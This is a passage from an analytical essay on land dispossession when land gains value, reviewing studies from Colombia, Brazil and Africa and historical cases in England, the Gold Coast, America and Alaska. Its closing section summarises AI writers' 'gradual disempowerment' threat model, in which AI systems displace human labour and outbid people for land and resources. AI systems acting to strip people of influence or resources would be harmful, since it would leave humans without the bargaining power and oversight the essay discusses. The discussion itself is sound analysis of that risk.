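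There are far fewer figures for energy minerals such as lithium, because the Land Matrix covers mining mainly through case studies. According to CIRAD's *The mineral rush*, most investors in its mining data come from Canada, the United States, Russia, China and the European Union, while most of the land is in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Many of the new mines are in places where people already lack secure access to land and food. Mining companies have to go where the ore is, so they have less freedom than sugar companies to choose countries where villagers have few rights. Mineral discoveries could therefore be a fairer test than farmland of what happens to weak holders when their land rises in value.

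## Local studies of price rises and land deals

Comparing districts within one country is a better way to test the effect of rising land value than comparing countries during a single boom. When the world price of a crop rises, land gains more value in districts that grow it than in other districts under the same government and laws. Economists have made this comparison in Colombia, where officials recorded how many people fled each municipality.

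### Palm oil and displacement in Colombia

By 2018 more than 5.7 million Colombians were displaced within their own country. Left-wing guerrillas and right-wing paramilitaries had both driven people out, sometimes to control territory and sometimes to get their land. Palm oil added to the demand for land, because the trees take about five years to bear and large plantations are the most profitable. Growers added about 4,500 hectares a year before 2002 and about 23,300 a year afterwards, as world demand rose and the government subsidised palm as a replacement for coca.

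Millán-Quijano and Pulgarín (2023), in *Oiling up the field*, compared 75 municipalities that grew palm before 2002 with 427 in the same regions that had suitably low-lying land but grew none. They ignored later planting when they chose the two groups, because growers might have moved to places where violence had already emptied the land. Colombia produced less than 4 percent of the world's palm oil, so its conflict could hardly have affected the price. The core of their model is

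D<sub>it</sub> = αC<sub>i</sub> ln P<sub>t−1</sub> + other factors,

where D<sub>it</sub> is the number of people displaced from municipality i in year t per 100,000 inhabitants, C<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a palm municipality and 0 for any other, and P<sub>t−1</sub> is the previous year's world price. A positive α means that displacement rises more with the price where palm grows. The other factors include lasting differences between municipalities and changes that affected a whole region in a given year.

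The price rose by about 48 percent between 2001 and 2006. Millán-Quijano and Pulgarín estimate that this raised displacement in palm municipalities by 1,053 people per 100,000, or about 584 people in a municipality of average size. Displacement was falling in both groups at the time, but more slowly where palm grew, and the price rise accounts for about 73 percent of the difference between the groups. The estimated effect was positive in all 40 versions of the calculation and statistically significant in 31.

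They also calculate that the price rise explains only 6.6 percent of all displacement from palm municipalities between 2002 and 2007. This is probably too low. The model relates each year's displacement to the previous year's price, so 584 is the increase in a single year, but they compare it with a six-year total. Even so, most people who fled these municipalities probably left for other reasons.

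The price had no effect between 1993 and 2001, or between 2008 and 2014. By 2007 more than 30,000 paramilitary fighters had demobilised, and growers then began to sell more of their oil as biodiesel within Colombia. Either change could explain why the effect disappeared. Millán-Quijano and Pulgarín also compared municipalities just inside the altitude and temperature limits for growing palm with those just outside. They found no significant effect for 2002–2007, though few of these places grew any palm.

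Armed control is a separate measure of bargaining power. The effect of the price was about twice as large where paramilitaries operated without guerrillas as where neither group was present. It was small where the two groups competed. These differences are only weakly significant, but they fit the fourth part of the dispossession claim.

The evidence on land titles is less clear. Millán-Quijano and Pulgarín divided the municipalities into four groups by the share of land with official registration. They conclude that prices led to displacement where few owners had registered their land, but the effect was significant only in the second group. If insecure title had steadily increased the danger, the estimates should have risen or fallen steadily across the four groups. The result for farm size is easier to interpret. The effect was largest in the quarter of municipalities where land was most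 evenly divided, and significant only there, which suggests that small farmers were the easiest to drive out.

Displacement is an imperfect measure of dispossession, because a family can flee without losing its land for good. But since a 2011 law allowed displaced people to reclaim land, they have filed more claims per displaced person in palm municipalities than elsewhere. Land ownership also became more concentrated in the two regions where the price had increased displacement. *Dispossession and The Memory of the Earth* (2021), an investigation by Forensic Architecture with Colombia's Truth Commission, traced how peasants' land in the banana region of Urabá passed to plantation companies.

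Other studies of Colombia reached similar conclusions. Bandiera (2021) found that higher banana prices increased displacement in municipalities suited to the crop, mainly when paramilitary power was at its peak. Millán-Quijano and Pulgarín estimated that a 10 percent price rise displaced about 16 people in an average banana municipality and 141 in an average palm municipality. Tellez (2021), in *Land, Opportunism, and Displacement in Civil Wars*, combined municipal records with a survey and concluded that local elites and their paramilitary allies used the war to take land for palm. Hurtado, Pereira-Villa and Villa (2017), in *Oil palm development and forced displacement in Colombia*, found more displacement in parts of the Magdalena region where the area under palm had grown. This result is harder to interpret than those of the price studies, because growers may have planted palm on land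 that people had already fled.

### Crops that need their growers

Higher crop prices do not always make small farmers less secure. *Forced Displacement* (Palacios 2012) models a businessman allied with the armed group that controls a region. He can either buy a crop from peasants or evict them and grow it himself. Suppose a harvest sells for 100 and the peasants want 70 for it, so he earns 30 by buying it. If growing the crop himself would cost 60 in wages and eviction would cost 15, he would earn only 25 and would do better to leave them alone. If the crop needs only 30 in wages, he would earn 55 by evicting them.

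Coffee needs far more labour than palm, and earlier research found that higher coffee prices reduced violence in Colombia, probably because farm work then paid better than fighting. Guardado (2018), in *Land tenure, price shocks, and insurgency*, found that in Peru and Colombia falling prices made conflict worse where individual ownership was common. The palm results also suggest that workers are safer when employers depend on them, as Demsetz's fur traders depended on their hunters. The palm price had no significant effect in municipalities with fewer than 5,000 rural inhabitants, where labour was scarce, and its largest effect in those with more than 10,000.

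Even where higher coffee prices reduced violence, they affected who acquired land. Albertus (2019), in *The effect of commodity price shocks on public lands distribution*, studied roughly 250,000 grants of public land in Colombia. When the world coffee price rose, the government made more grants in municipalities suited to coffee. Demsetz's theory predicts this increase, but Albertus also reports that organised cultivators won grants at the expense of squatters. A squatter could therefore lose the chance to own his plot through an ordinary administrative decision, and counts of displaced people would not include him.

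In *The perversion of public land distribution by landed elites*, Faguet, Sanchez and Villaveces (2020) found that the same programme's land grants between 1960 and 2010 made ownership more equal where farms were already small or medium-sized. They blame large landowners for the programme's failures elsewhere.

### Contested titles in Brazil

Brazil's constitution requires land to serve a "social function", and in the Amazon this has usually meant clearing forest. Squatters who put idle land to productive use can apply for the right to use it after one year and for title after five. The government is supposed to pay the previous owner the market price, but often pays less. Settlers and ranchers therefore both have reason to clear land, and sometimes to fight over it. The Amazon states had at least 280 land-related murders between 1997 and 2010.

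When the government creates a nature reserve or recognises an Indigenous territory, clearing the forest there no longer gives anyone a claim to it. Fetzer and Marden (2016), in *Take what you can*, used this change to measure the effect of contested title in 792 municipalities. On average, a municipality had 0.045 land-related murders and attempted murders a year. Protecting all of a municipality's land rather than none reduced this number by an estimated 0.071. The reduction is larger than the average, so contested title could account for all the local violence over land. Overall homicides did not fall, and neither environmental fines nor local output changed significantly, so better policing is unlikely to explain the drop.

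The government may have chosen unusual places for reserves, so Fetzer and Marden also compared neighbouring municipalities that shared a reserve but had different amounts of land inside it. The effect was larger, but it halved when they added surrounding municipalities. Some of the violence had probably moved nearby, so total violence fell by less than the local figures suggest.

This study tests the effect of land title, not land value. It gives good evidence that people fight over land with contested ownership, but it does not show whether they fight more when prices rise. Fewer murders also do not necessarily mean that weak holders did better, because an Indigenous community gained exclusive use of its territory while poor settlers lost a way to acquire a farm.

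Another Brazilian study comes closer to testing the effect of rising land value. In the mid-1990s, market reforms and new technology made large commercial farming more profitable. In *Agricultural modernization and redistributive conflict*, Falcone and Rosenberg (2025) found that the spread of this farming increased the number of land occupations. An earlier version by Rosenberg and Falcone, *Agricultural Modernization and Land Conflict*, suggests that the rural poor had fewer jobs and less land they could use informally. If so, the occupations were partly a response to these earlier losses. In *Sow soy and harvest conflict?*, a summary of the research, Falcone (2020) recommends clearer property rights and insurance for people who lose from modernisation. Both would be needed, since clarifying some people's rights can leave others with none.

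### Completed and failed deals in Africa

Investors choose places with good soil, water and roads, and such places may have more protests whether or not a deal goes ahead. Dries (2026), in *The Dispossessed*, tried to separate the effect of a deal from that of its location by comparing 1,107 deals that went into operation with 284 that collapsed before production began. The deals come from the Land Matrix database and span 38 African countries. For each site, Dries counted the protests and riots within 50 kilometres in every year from 1997 to 2025.

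Failed deals are a useful comparison because investors had wanted those sites too, and protest at the two groups of sites had followed similar trends before negotiations began. The estimated effect of a completed deal is the change in protest at its site minus the change at failed sites in the same country. Dries estimates that completed deals led to about 1.48 more protests and riots a year per location, compared with an average of 0.94 beforehand. The increase lasted at least ten years.

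The comparison would mislead if villagers' resistance had caused deals to fail, because the failed sites would then be unusually prone to unrest. Dries therefore excluded the 67 of 351 failed deals with evidence of local opposition, but could confirm an unrelated cause for only 83 of the remaining 284. The estimate changed little when Dries used only those 83, or replaced the failed deals with sites where investors completed a deal five to ten years later.

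| Version of the comparison | Extra protests and riots a year |
|---|---|
| All 284 failed deals | 1.48 |
| The 83 failures with a confirmed unrelated cause | 1.28 |
| Sites with a deal five to ten years later | 1.36 |
| Effect measured from the start of operations instead of negotiations | 0.98 |
| Domestic investors only | 1.79 |
| Foreign investors only | 1.40 |

The failed deals were larger than the completed ones, with a median of 11,950 hectares against 3,600, and 84 percent involved foreign investors, compared with 61 percent of completed deals. Their sites were also less populated and had fewer protests, averaging 0.24 a year in the five years before negotiations, against 0.70 at completed sites. If protests had doubled everywhere, completed sites would have gained 0.70 a year and failed sites 0.24, and the difference of 0.46 would have looked like an effect of the deals. The similar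 earlier trends at the two groups of sites make this less worrying, but protests became much more common in the records over these years, so a general increase could explain part of the result.

The estimate is also less precise than one would expect from the number of deals. About 92 percent of completed deals had another within 100 kilometres, so the same protest often counts towards several of them. When similarities between nearby sites are taken into account, the 95 percent range is about 0.3 to 2.7 extra protests a year.

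Many of the protests may have had nothing to do with the land deal. A circle with a radius of 50 kilometres covers about 785,000 hectares, and the median completed deal would take up less than half a percent of it. Dries found that news coverage of property rights, corruption and farming increased near completed deals, which makes a connection more plausible, but did not classify the protests by cause.

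The number of protests also does not measure how much land people lost. Villagers may protest over wages, water or broken promises while keeping their fields, and people driven out by armed men may be unable to protest. The Colombian and African studies therefore measure different things, and a larger effect in one does not mean more people lost land there.

### Losses and gains for households

Surveys of families give a better idea of how much people lose when they lose land. Millán-Quijano and Pulgarín cite an estimate by Ibáñez and Vélez that displacement costs a Colombian household 37 percent of its lifetime consumption on average, and around 80 percent if it is poor. These families lost homes, work and neighbours as well as land, and many fled for reasons unrelated to any crop. The estimate therefore probably overstates what a family would lose by giving up some of its land and staying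 in the village.

Palm has also made some households better off. Millán-Quijano and Pulgarín cite a 2019 study of Indonesia by Kubitza and others, which found that wages and small farmers' incomes rose as palm expanded, and found no evidence that the expansion made the labour market more unequal. But small farmers still have some land, so their incomes are a poor guide to what happened to families who lost all of theirs. Other research documented 630 land conflicts between Indonesian palm companies and local communities.

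Some rural families can gain from a boom while others in the same country lose their land. In Colombia, palm jobs grew from about 61,000 in 2002 to 151,000 in 2016, and some small farmers joined large producers in government-backed alliances. But displaced people who returned to reclaim their land found contracts with forged signatures or prices below the official valuation. A plantation job clearly benefited a family that kept its farm, but it may not have compensated a family that had lost one.

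These household studies measure the effects of displacement and of a growing industry, but neither isolates the effect of a particular land deal. To do that, researchers would have to survey families before the deal and again some years later, along with similar families nearby who kept their land. They would also need to find the people who had moved away, since the families who lost most may be the hardest to trace.

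### Who the stronger party is

Dries argues that domestic elites are more often to blame than the foreign companies on which critics of the land rush have concentrated. An investor from the capital may know which official to approach and which chief might agree, and faces less scrutiny from campaigners and international lenders. Protests increased more after domestic deals than after foreign ones. The increase came mainly from deals for food crops, which often replace the fields and pastures that families live on. Deals for biofuels and other non-food crops had no similar effect. In a separate comparison with later deals, protests increased by 3.6 a year where the land had belonged to communities and by 2.1 where it had belonged to the state.

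The evidence against domestic investors is weaker than this argument suggests. The difference between 1.79 and 1.40 is well within the margin of error, and the domestic estimate relies on only 45 failed deals. Dries classified investors by nationality and had no measure of their political connections. The Land Matrix also misses many domestic deals, and if it is more likely to record disputed ones, the estimate for domestic investors will be too high.

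Using surveys from about 2008 to 2023, Dries found that near completed land deals, trust in traditional leaders fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, and the share of people who had contacted one fell by about 8 percentage points. The leaders may have taken the benefits of the deals for themselves. But in many African countries the state can lease unregistered land without their consent, so villagers may also have lost faith in leaders who tried to stop a deal and failed. The surveys do not distinguish between these explanations.

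The state can also take land for itself, with no foreign investor or corrupt chief involved. In the 1970s and 1980s, a Tanzanian state company displaced tens of thousands of Barabaig herders to grow wheat on the Basotu Plains. The herders moved their animals between pastures, and the government classed the land as unoccupied.

In Colombia the stronger party was usually an alliance. Palm growers wanted land, paramilitaries could drive people off it, and the national government subsidised palm but did not stop growers from taking land by force. The effect of palm prices on displacement was also larger in municipalities that had given more votes to President Álvaro Uribe, whose government promoted the crop. Millán-Quijano and Pulgarín suggest that growers there expected more help from the state. If so, both political support and the higher world price made land there more valuable to them.

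## Cases where weak holders kept their land or won compensation

Historians and economists mostly study dispossession in the places where it happened, so their work cannot show how often holders keep their land when its value rises. Suppose land gains value in 100 districts and the holders lose it in 20 of them. A historian who studies only those 20 will find rising value before every loss, even though holders in the other 80 kept their land.

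The five cases here have the opposite bias, because each is known for holders who kept land or got something for it. We cannot use them to estimate how often weak holders keep their land either, but they do show what some holders had that the Sioux and the householders of Burton Latimer lacked.

### Copyholders after the Black Death

In the early fourteenth century many English peasants were villeins, unfree tenants who owed their lord labour or other dues and could not sue him over their land in the king's courts. *A Brief Guide to Modern Manorial Law* (Stafford, 2025) describes a system in which royal power was weak and peasants depended on a lord for land and protection. The Black Death of 1348–49 killed between a third and a half of the population. Lords now had too few tenants for their land, and a villein who disliked his terms could slip away to a manor that offered better ones. Parliament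 tried to cap wages and keep workers where they were, with little lasting success.

Bailey (2014) argues in *The transformation of customary tenures in southern England c1350* that villein tenure began to decline immediately after the plague, much earlier than historians had thought. Lords dropped the servile language from their grants and moved towards money rents. They also increasingly gave tenants a copy of their entry in the manor court roll as proof of title, which is how copyhold got its name. By about 1400, tenants in the east and south-east tended to hold land that they could pass to their heirs, while those in the west and centre more often held it only for the lives of one or more named people.

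The plague made land cheaper, so the sixteenth century, when the population recovered and rents rose, is a more direct test of the dispossession claim. How much a family kept then depended on the terms its ancestors had obtained. A family might pay a customary rent of £1 a year for land that would now let for £5. If it had a heritable copyhold with a fixed entry fee, each generation kept the £4 difference. At Atherstone, copyholders could bequeath, sell or mortgage their land without the lord's permission by paying a standard fee, which made their tenure almost equivalent to freehold, according to Our Warwickshire's *What is Copyhold?* A family whose tenure lasted only for the lifetimes of named people eventually had to ask for a new grant. If custom did not fix the fee, the lord could refuse, or demand up to about £50 for another 20 years, which is what £4 a year over that period is worth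 at 5 percent interest.

Many of these families became yeomen, small farmers with secure tenure. Allen, in *Enclosure and the Yeoman*, credits small open-field farmers with a considerable part of the growth in English farm productivity between the Middle Ages and the nineteenth century. Even so, landlords replaced most of the yeomen of the south Midlands with large tenant farms, by buying some of them out and no longer renewing other families' grants.

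Copyhold also protected the registered tenant, who was often not the person working the land. Estimates from scattered manors suggest that subtenants farmed from half to over four-fifths of the land under copyhold and similar leases in the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries. When rents rose, a copyholder could pass the increase on to his subtenant.

### The Gold Coast

In the Gold Coast, now part of Ghana, first gold and then cocoa raised the value of land. By the late 1880s, chiefs were granting more and more mining concessions to Europeans. Lahouel (2011) explains in *British Land Legislation in the Gold Coast (1876-1897)* that a chief held land as a trustee and needed his councillors' consent to sell it, and that family land needed the consent of senior relatives.

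In 1894 the colonial government introduced a bill to give the Crown all minerals, forests and "waste land". Much of this land was fallow that farmers intended to return to. Chiefs and townspeople sent petitions, and people burned the bush on the land to show it was theirs. A new governor, William Maxwell, tried again in 1897. His bill reduced Africans to "settlers" who would lose their rights to land they left unused for five years, and chiefs would need his approval to grant concessions. Maxwell said he wanted to stop speculators from getting land for absurdly small sums, but he also wanted revenue.

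Opponents founded the Aborigines' Rights Protection Society at Cape Coast in April 1897. Its leaders included lawyers and teachers, many of them related to chiefs. They helped the chiefs write petitions, hired lawyers to address the colony's Legislative Council and started a newspaper. They argued that Britain had never acquired the land by conquest or treaty, and they could cite a Colonial Office letter of 1887 that described the soil as "in the hands of the natives". Maxwell had served in Malaya, where the rulers he dealt with were absolute sovereigns. His opponents replied that a Gold Coast chief was only a trustee, so he had no sovereign right over land for the Crown to take over.

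In 1898 three delegates sailed to London and met the colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain. He promised that native law would continue to govern how land passed from one holder to another and that a judicial court would settle disputes. The government dropped the bill.

Chamberlain had other reasons to give way. A tax revolt was under way in Sierra Leone and war was approaching in South Africa. Maxwell had died, so a retreat would embarrass fewer people. Chambers of commerce in London, Liverpool and Manchester had also attacked the bill over its 5 percent levy on minerals and other products. Lahouel thinks the lack of settler pressure helped the Africans greatly. That seems right, since Chamberlain could satisfy them without refusing land to a large group of British farmers.

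Cocoa then made the forest much more valuable. The Gold Coast began exporting it regularly in 1891 and was the world's largest producer by 1910–11. Europeans owned almost none of the farmland, according to *Labour and land in Ghana, 1874-1939* (Austin 2007). African farmers planted the trees, often on land they had bought or rented well before they needed it.

The British built the first railway into the Gold Coast's interior mainly for the gold mines, and by 1903 it had reached Kumasi. In its first year it carried goods for about 11 pence per ton-mile, compared with 30 to 60 pence for porters. Africans used it to export cocoa, whereas in Kenya the government used a new railway to bring in settlers. Britain ruled both colonies, and they got their railways within a few years of each other, so a rise in land value was not enough by itself to cause dispossession. But the colonies also differed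 in climate, disease and existing trade, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the protest.

Within the Gold Coast, some people gained much more than others. In the district of Akyem Abuakwa, sub-chiefs sold land to farmers from neighbouring areas for an average of about £1 an acre in 1905–7. Their own subjects might have wanted that land a generation later. Asante chiefs mostly refused to sell, but they began charging outsiders about a third of the cocoa crop for land that had previously cost little or nothing. By the 1940s, all the suitable land in one part of Ashanti was already planted, so young men growing up there had to work as sharecroppers or move west.

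Chiefs also went on granting concessions to companies. Officials later found that the concession notices covered more than 25,000 square miles, more than the whole area of the Gold Coast Colony, and that perhaps 12,000 were still under claim. When an MP complained that a 1900 ordinance let chiefs sell tribal land to whites, Winston Churchill replied for the government that the ordinance gave chiefs no new rights and was meant to regulate those they had (Hansard, 1908). The 1897 campaign had protected communities from the Crown, but not from their own elites.

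### Epping Forest and the London commons

By the 1860s the growth of London had made nearby commons far more valuable for building than for grazing. Lords of manors argued that the statute of 1235 let them enclose the land because so few people still used common rights. Epping Forest, north-east of the city, had about 6,000 acres of open land in 1851, and within twenty years the lords had enclosed half of it. In many parts of the forest, an enclosed acre would be worth £1,000 or more.

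At Loughton the lord of the manor, John Maitland, fenced about 1,300 acres and left about nine for the villagers' recreation. He had compensated the tenants whose rights he recognised. But the villagers also had a custom of lopping branches for firewood every winter, and the woodman Thomas Willingale kept doing it. Maitland summoned him before the magistrates in December 1865, according to British History Online, and members of Willingale's family later went to prison for lopping.

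Willingale, a labourer, could hardly have fought Maitland alone. The Commons Preservation Society, a new pressure group with several MPs among its members, raised £1,000 for a lawsuit in his name. Maitland's lawyers relied on the rule from Gateward's Case that inhabitants are too uncertain a body to hold such a right. The judge let the suit proceed because the villagers claimed their right came from the Crown, which could make a valid grant to inhabitants even though a private landowner could not. Willingale struggled to find work or lodgings in Loughton, so the society paid him a pound a week. He reportedly refused as much as £500 to drop the suit. He died in 1870 before the trial, but the suit had kept the trees standing for four years.

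The society then needed a richer commoner. The Corporation of London, which governed the City, had common rights because it owned 200 acres near the forest, which it had bought for a cemetery. The society's solicitor, Robert Hunter, searched the old records and found that the commoners of each manor could graze their animals over the entire forest. Each lord had assumed he needed to settle only with his own tenants. If Hunter was right, a single commoner could challenge every enclosure in the forest.

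The Corporation sued in 1871. It had a duty on grain, worth about £20,000 a year, to pay for preserving open spaces. In November 1874 the judge, Sir George Jessel, ruled that the lords had taken other people's property without their consent. He ordered them to remove fences put up since 1851 and to pay the costs. The Spectator wrote that week that the defendants "would have ruined any private suitor".

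Delay kept far more land open than the compromise the government proposed in 1870, which would have kept only 600 acres for the public. At a meeting of the society, a proposal to accept the bill as a basis for negotiation failed by one vote. After the judgment, the Corporation bought the lords' interests in about 3,000 acres for an average of £20 an acre, because land that nobody could enclose was worth little to them. An act of 1878 kept the forest open permanently.

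The act preserved the commoners' grazing rights, as the extract in Essex Field Club shows, but abolished lopping. The Loughton villagers' allies had wanted a place for Londoners to walk more than they wanted firewood for labourers. The Corporation opposed compensating the villagers, although Willingale's case had helped to save the forest. An arbitrator decided that their lopping custom was valid, and the compensation paid for a public hall.

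The society fought similar campaigns elsewhere. *The Commons Preservation Society and the Campaign for Berkhamsted Common, 1866–70* (Cowell, 2002) describes how it organised a crowd to break the fences at Berkhamsted Common in March 1866. In *Saving Open Spaces*, its successor, the Open Spaces Society, also claims a vital part in rescuing Hampstead Heath and Wimbledon Common. Rural commons did much worse. Between 1845 and 1869 Parliament approved the enclosure of 614,800 acres and set aside about 4,000 for recreation and labourers' gardens. Commons near London survived although their land had gained more value, probably because the city's growth had also surrounded many of them with wealthy residents who wanted open space.

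### Squatters on American public land

White squatters on public land in the United States were weak holders in law, because the government owned the land and intended to auction it. Murtazashvili explains in *Property rights, selective enforcement, and the destruction of wealth on Indian lands* that they responded by forming claim clubs. A club had written rules for claiming land and settling disputes, and usually let each member claim 160 to 320 acres. At the auction, members agreed not to bid against one another and threatened outsiders who did. In Iowa, dozens of clubs got land for their members at the government's minimum price. At $1.25 an acre, a 160-acre farm cost $200, which was $600 less than a speculator willing to pay $5 an acre would have paid.

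Congress passed dozens of laws between 1800 and 1854 that let squatters buy their claims before anyone else could bid. Murtazashvili considers the general law of 1830 the most important. The Preemption Act of 1841 made the right permanent for future settlers, who could buy up to 160 acres at the minimum price. Land speculators had lobbied for evictions, but the squatters were numerous and expensive to remove. Male squatters could also vote, and new western states gave them more representatives in Congress.

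The act of 1841 applied only where the government had already extinguished Native title. In 1830, the year it passed the general preemption law, Congress also passed the Indian Removal Act, under which the government moved eastern nations across the Mississippi.

Neither the squatters nor the Native nations held deeds from the United States, but both had their own rules about who could use which land. In the East, some Native clans marked the corners of their fields with stones bearing their names. Congress turned the squatters' rules into legal title and overrode the nations' rules. Murtazashvili calls this selective enforcement, in which a state protects some people's property at the expense of others. Since the government recognised the squatters' informal rights, informality is unlikely to explain why Native nations lost their land.

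### Oil and the Alaska settlement

Alaska became a state in 1959 with the right to choose more than 100 million acres of federal land. Alaska Natives had never signed treaties giving up their claims to it. Their legal position was weak because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1955, in a case about Tlingit timber, that the government owed no compensation for taking Native land unless Congress had recognised their title to it. But their claims could still delay other people's plans for the land. As the state began choosing land, Native groups filed objections, and in 1966 the Interior Secretary, Stewart Udall, stopped transferring land until Congress settled the claims.

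In 1968 oil companies found the largest oilfield in North America at Prudhoe Bay. The state of Alaska had already chosen that land, and in 1969 it sold drilling leases there for $900 million. The companies needed a pipeline across some 800 miles of the state, much of it under Native claims. In 1970 a federal judge stopped the government from permitting construction across land that one village claimed. The companies then had good reason to support a settlement of the claims, since they could not safely spend billions of dollars on a pipeline while its route was in dispute.

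*Restoring the Land* (Feffer 2026) reports that the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 gave Alaska Natives about 45 million acres, which Congress divided among 12 regional corporations and about 200 village corporations. They also received $962.5 million, more than half of it from future mineral revenue. In return, they lost their claims to the rest of Alaska and their aboriginal hunting and fishing rights. If the money was payment for the other 320 million acres or so, it came to about $3 an acre.

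The settlement was a much better result than the Sioux got in the Black Hills, although both peoples held land in the way of a mineral boom. It was still a small share of the gain, since the cash was only slightly more than the state had earned from one lease sale. The settlement also turned land that communities had used together into company property, with individual Natives as shareholders. To prevent losses like those that had followed allotment, Congress barred shareholders from selling their shares for 20 years, and later extended the restriction unless a corporation's shareholders voted to end it.

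### Does formal recognition protect holders?

Gold Coast farmers planted trees that would bear for 30 years or more, although the British never made land registration compulsory. Māori owners and Native American allottees got formal titles and lost much of their land, because the titles made the land easier to buy. A registered title is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping land.

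Recent trials of land registration have had mixed results. In Benin, officials and residents mapped customary plots and marked the boundaries with stones in villages chosen by lottery. Markus Goldstein and colleagues reported in 2018 that households on the mapped land invested more in trees and other long-lived crops, but their harvests had not yet improved. Women moved some of their farming to less secure plots outside the village, apparently to guard those plots. In Zambia, Heather Huntington and Ajay Shenoy reported in 2021 that farmers felt more secure after a programme to certify their customary land but did not invest more in it.

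Results from satellite studies of Indigenous land also conflict. Allen Blackman and colleagues found in 2017 that forest clearing in the Peruvian Amazon fell by more than three-quarters around the time communities received title. That same year, Ariel BenYishay and colleagues found that formal recognition of Indigenous land in Brazil had no effect on deforestation. Forest cover is only an indirect measure of secure tenure. Forest may survive because outsiders stay away or because the community clears less.

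None of these studies shows whether registered holders keep their land when a powerful buyer or a government wants it. A register can help settle a boundary dispute between neighbours, but it offers less protection when the state that keeps the register is also taking the land. Murtazashvili notes that rural Chinese communities own their land collectively, yet local governments can acquire it, sell it in urban markets and keep the difference. Widespread protests have led the government to pay villagers more.

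Restrictions on sale protected Native land better than deeds did, but they also reduced farm productivity. Murtazashvili cites a study of 39 western reservations in the United States, where farming was 30 to 40 percent less productive on individual trust land than on land with full private title, and 80 to 90 percent less productive on tribal trust land. Part of this gap may be due to better soil on the privately owned land.

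### Land that tribes have regained

Feffer cites a count of 100 cases between 2003 and 2023 in which more than 70 tribes in the United States regained a total of about 420,000 acres. That is less than half a percent of the 90 million acres or more that tribes lost during allotment.

Between 2012 and 2024, a federal programme restored nearly 3 million acres to tribal ownership and paid more than 123,000 people $1.69 billion, or roughly $560 an acre. The money came from the settlement of a lawsuit over the government's mismanagement of trust accounts. The programme bought shares in allotted plots that individual Native owners still held. It therefore mainly reduced the divided ownership left by allotment and recovered little land from outsiders, although Feffer calls it an effective reversal of allotment.

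Tribes that regain land from outsiders usually do so through a purchase. In June 2025 the Yurok Tribe of northern California completed the recovery of 73 square miles along the Klamath River, which doubled its holdings. A conservation group had arranged the purchase from timber companies, using $56 million from private capital, cheap loans, tax credits and carbon credit sales, plus $8 million in public grants. The Northwestern Band of the Shoshone bought back about 350 acres around the site of an 1863 massacre of its people. An earlier plan for federal help had collapsed after local landowners objected, and the sale went ahead only after a younger generation inherited the property.

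A new source of value, such as carbon credits, can also help former holders, provided they control the income. An educator told Feffer that tribes in Maine keep buying land with money from carbon credits. But high land prices are an obstacle. In the territory of the Ajumawi band in California, a 2,800-acre ranch is for sale at $14 million, or $5,000 an acre.

Courts have restored authority over land more readily than ownership of it. In 2020 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Muscogee (Creek) reservation in Oklahoma still existed. Later rulings applied the same reasoning to other reservations, and tribal jurisdiction now covers nearly half of the state, but private owners kept their land.

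### What protected the holders

The sources of bargaining power differed a good deal among the five cases.

| Source of power | Copyholders | Gold Coast | Epping Forest | US squatters | Alaska Natives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | No | No | Few labourers could vote, but MPs helped | Yes | Yes, but as a minority |
| Courts | Later, against the lord | A threat more than a remedy | Decisive | Minor | Useful for delay |
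| Powerful allies | No | British merchants and philanthropists | Pressure group and Corporation of London | Western politicians | Oil companies, once they needed a settlement |
| Being needed | As tenants and workers | As cocoa growers, after the bill | No | As settlers on the frontier | No |
| Ability to delay or raise costs | Could leave the manor | Petitions and risk of unrest | Lawsuits | Too many to evict | Claims and lawsuits |
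| Taker needed secure title | No | Concession buyers did | Builders did | No | Yes |

The only feature common to all five cases is that the holders could make removal slow or expensive. This is less informative than it looks, because explaining each case this way comes close to choosing τ after the event. The particular means of delay are more informative. In Alaska and at Epping, the holders' claims cast doubt on a title that somebody else needed. Casting doubt on a title works best against a taker who has to raise money for a large, fixed investment, and works badly against settlers who will build a cabin on disputed land or a company strong enough to defend its plantation without a court.

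Courts and allies helped weak holders most when they had both. The commoners of Epping had good legal rights for centuries, but those rights stopped the enclosures only when a wealthy owner paid to prove them. But allies have their own aims, and their support can end once those are met. The oil companies wanted a quick settlement in Alaska and had no reason to care whether Natives received 45 million acres or twice as much.

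Weak holders can gain or lose when others need their labour. English tenants gained when labour was scarce because they could move to another manor. In later centuries, lords in much of eastern Europe responded to scarce labour by tightening serfdom. Austin finds that employers in nineteenth-century Asante used slaves because land was so easy to get that free people would not work for any wage an employer could afford. In Kenya, the settlers' need for workers was a reason to take land. Cocoa growers were safer because British merchants and the colonial government earned money from their crop while the growers farmed for themselves.

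Five chosen cases cannot show how much any of these advantages improves a holder's odds of keeping land. Many holders who lost their land had some of the same advantages. The Sioux had a treaty that required the consent of three-quarters of their men, the Maasai had lawyers, and the householders of Burton Latimer had an MP who spoke for them. If allies were as common among holders who lost their land as among those who kept it, having allies would not predict the outcome. To measure the effect, researchers would need a list of places where land gained value for an outside reason, such as a mineral discovery, with a record of the holders' votes, legal rights and allies before it happened. The list would have to include places where nothing was taken, which leave the fewest records.

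## How writers on AI use this history

The holders who kept their land could delay a taker, outvote him or offer him something he needed. Some writers on AI worry that people everywhere will lose these advantages if AI systems come to do nearly all work. The economy would no longer depend on people, though they would still own land, houses and company shares. In the models' terms, an AI-run business might earn far more from an acre than the acre's human owner could (a higher r<sub>e</sub>), while the owner would have less power to refuse or to demand payment (a lower τ).

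Most of these writers argue from colonial conquest or from the decline of Europe's landed aristocracy. They cite English enclosure less often, and not always in connection with people's property. Timcke, for example, compares it in *The Enclosure of the Mind* to how companies now meter and sell access to machine intelligence.

### Owners whom nobody needs

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that markets and governments serve people largely because they cannot run without them. Pay for labour makes up about 60 percent of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70 percent. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and staff the courts. If AI systems took over this work, elections might continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring the voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live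 on income from oil or similar sources and depend less on taxing their citizens. This could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone, because companies and governments would hand over the work as their competitors did so.

In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have less and less influence. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities.

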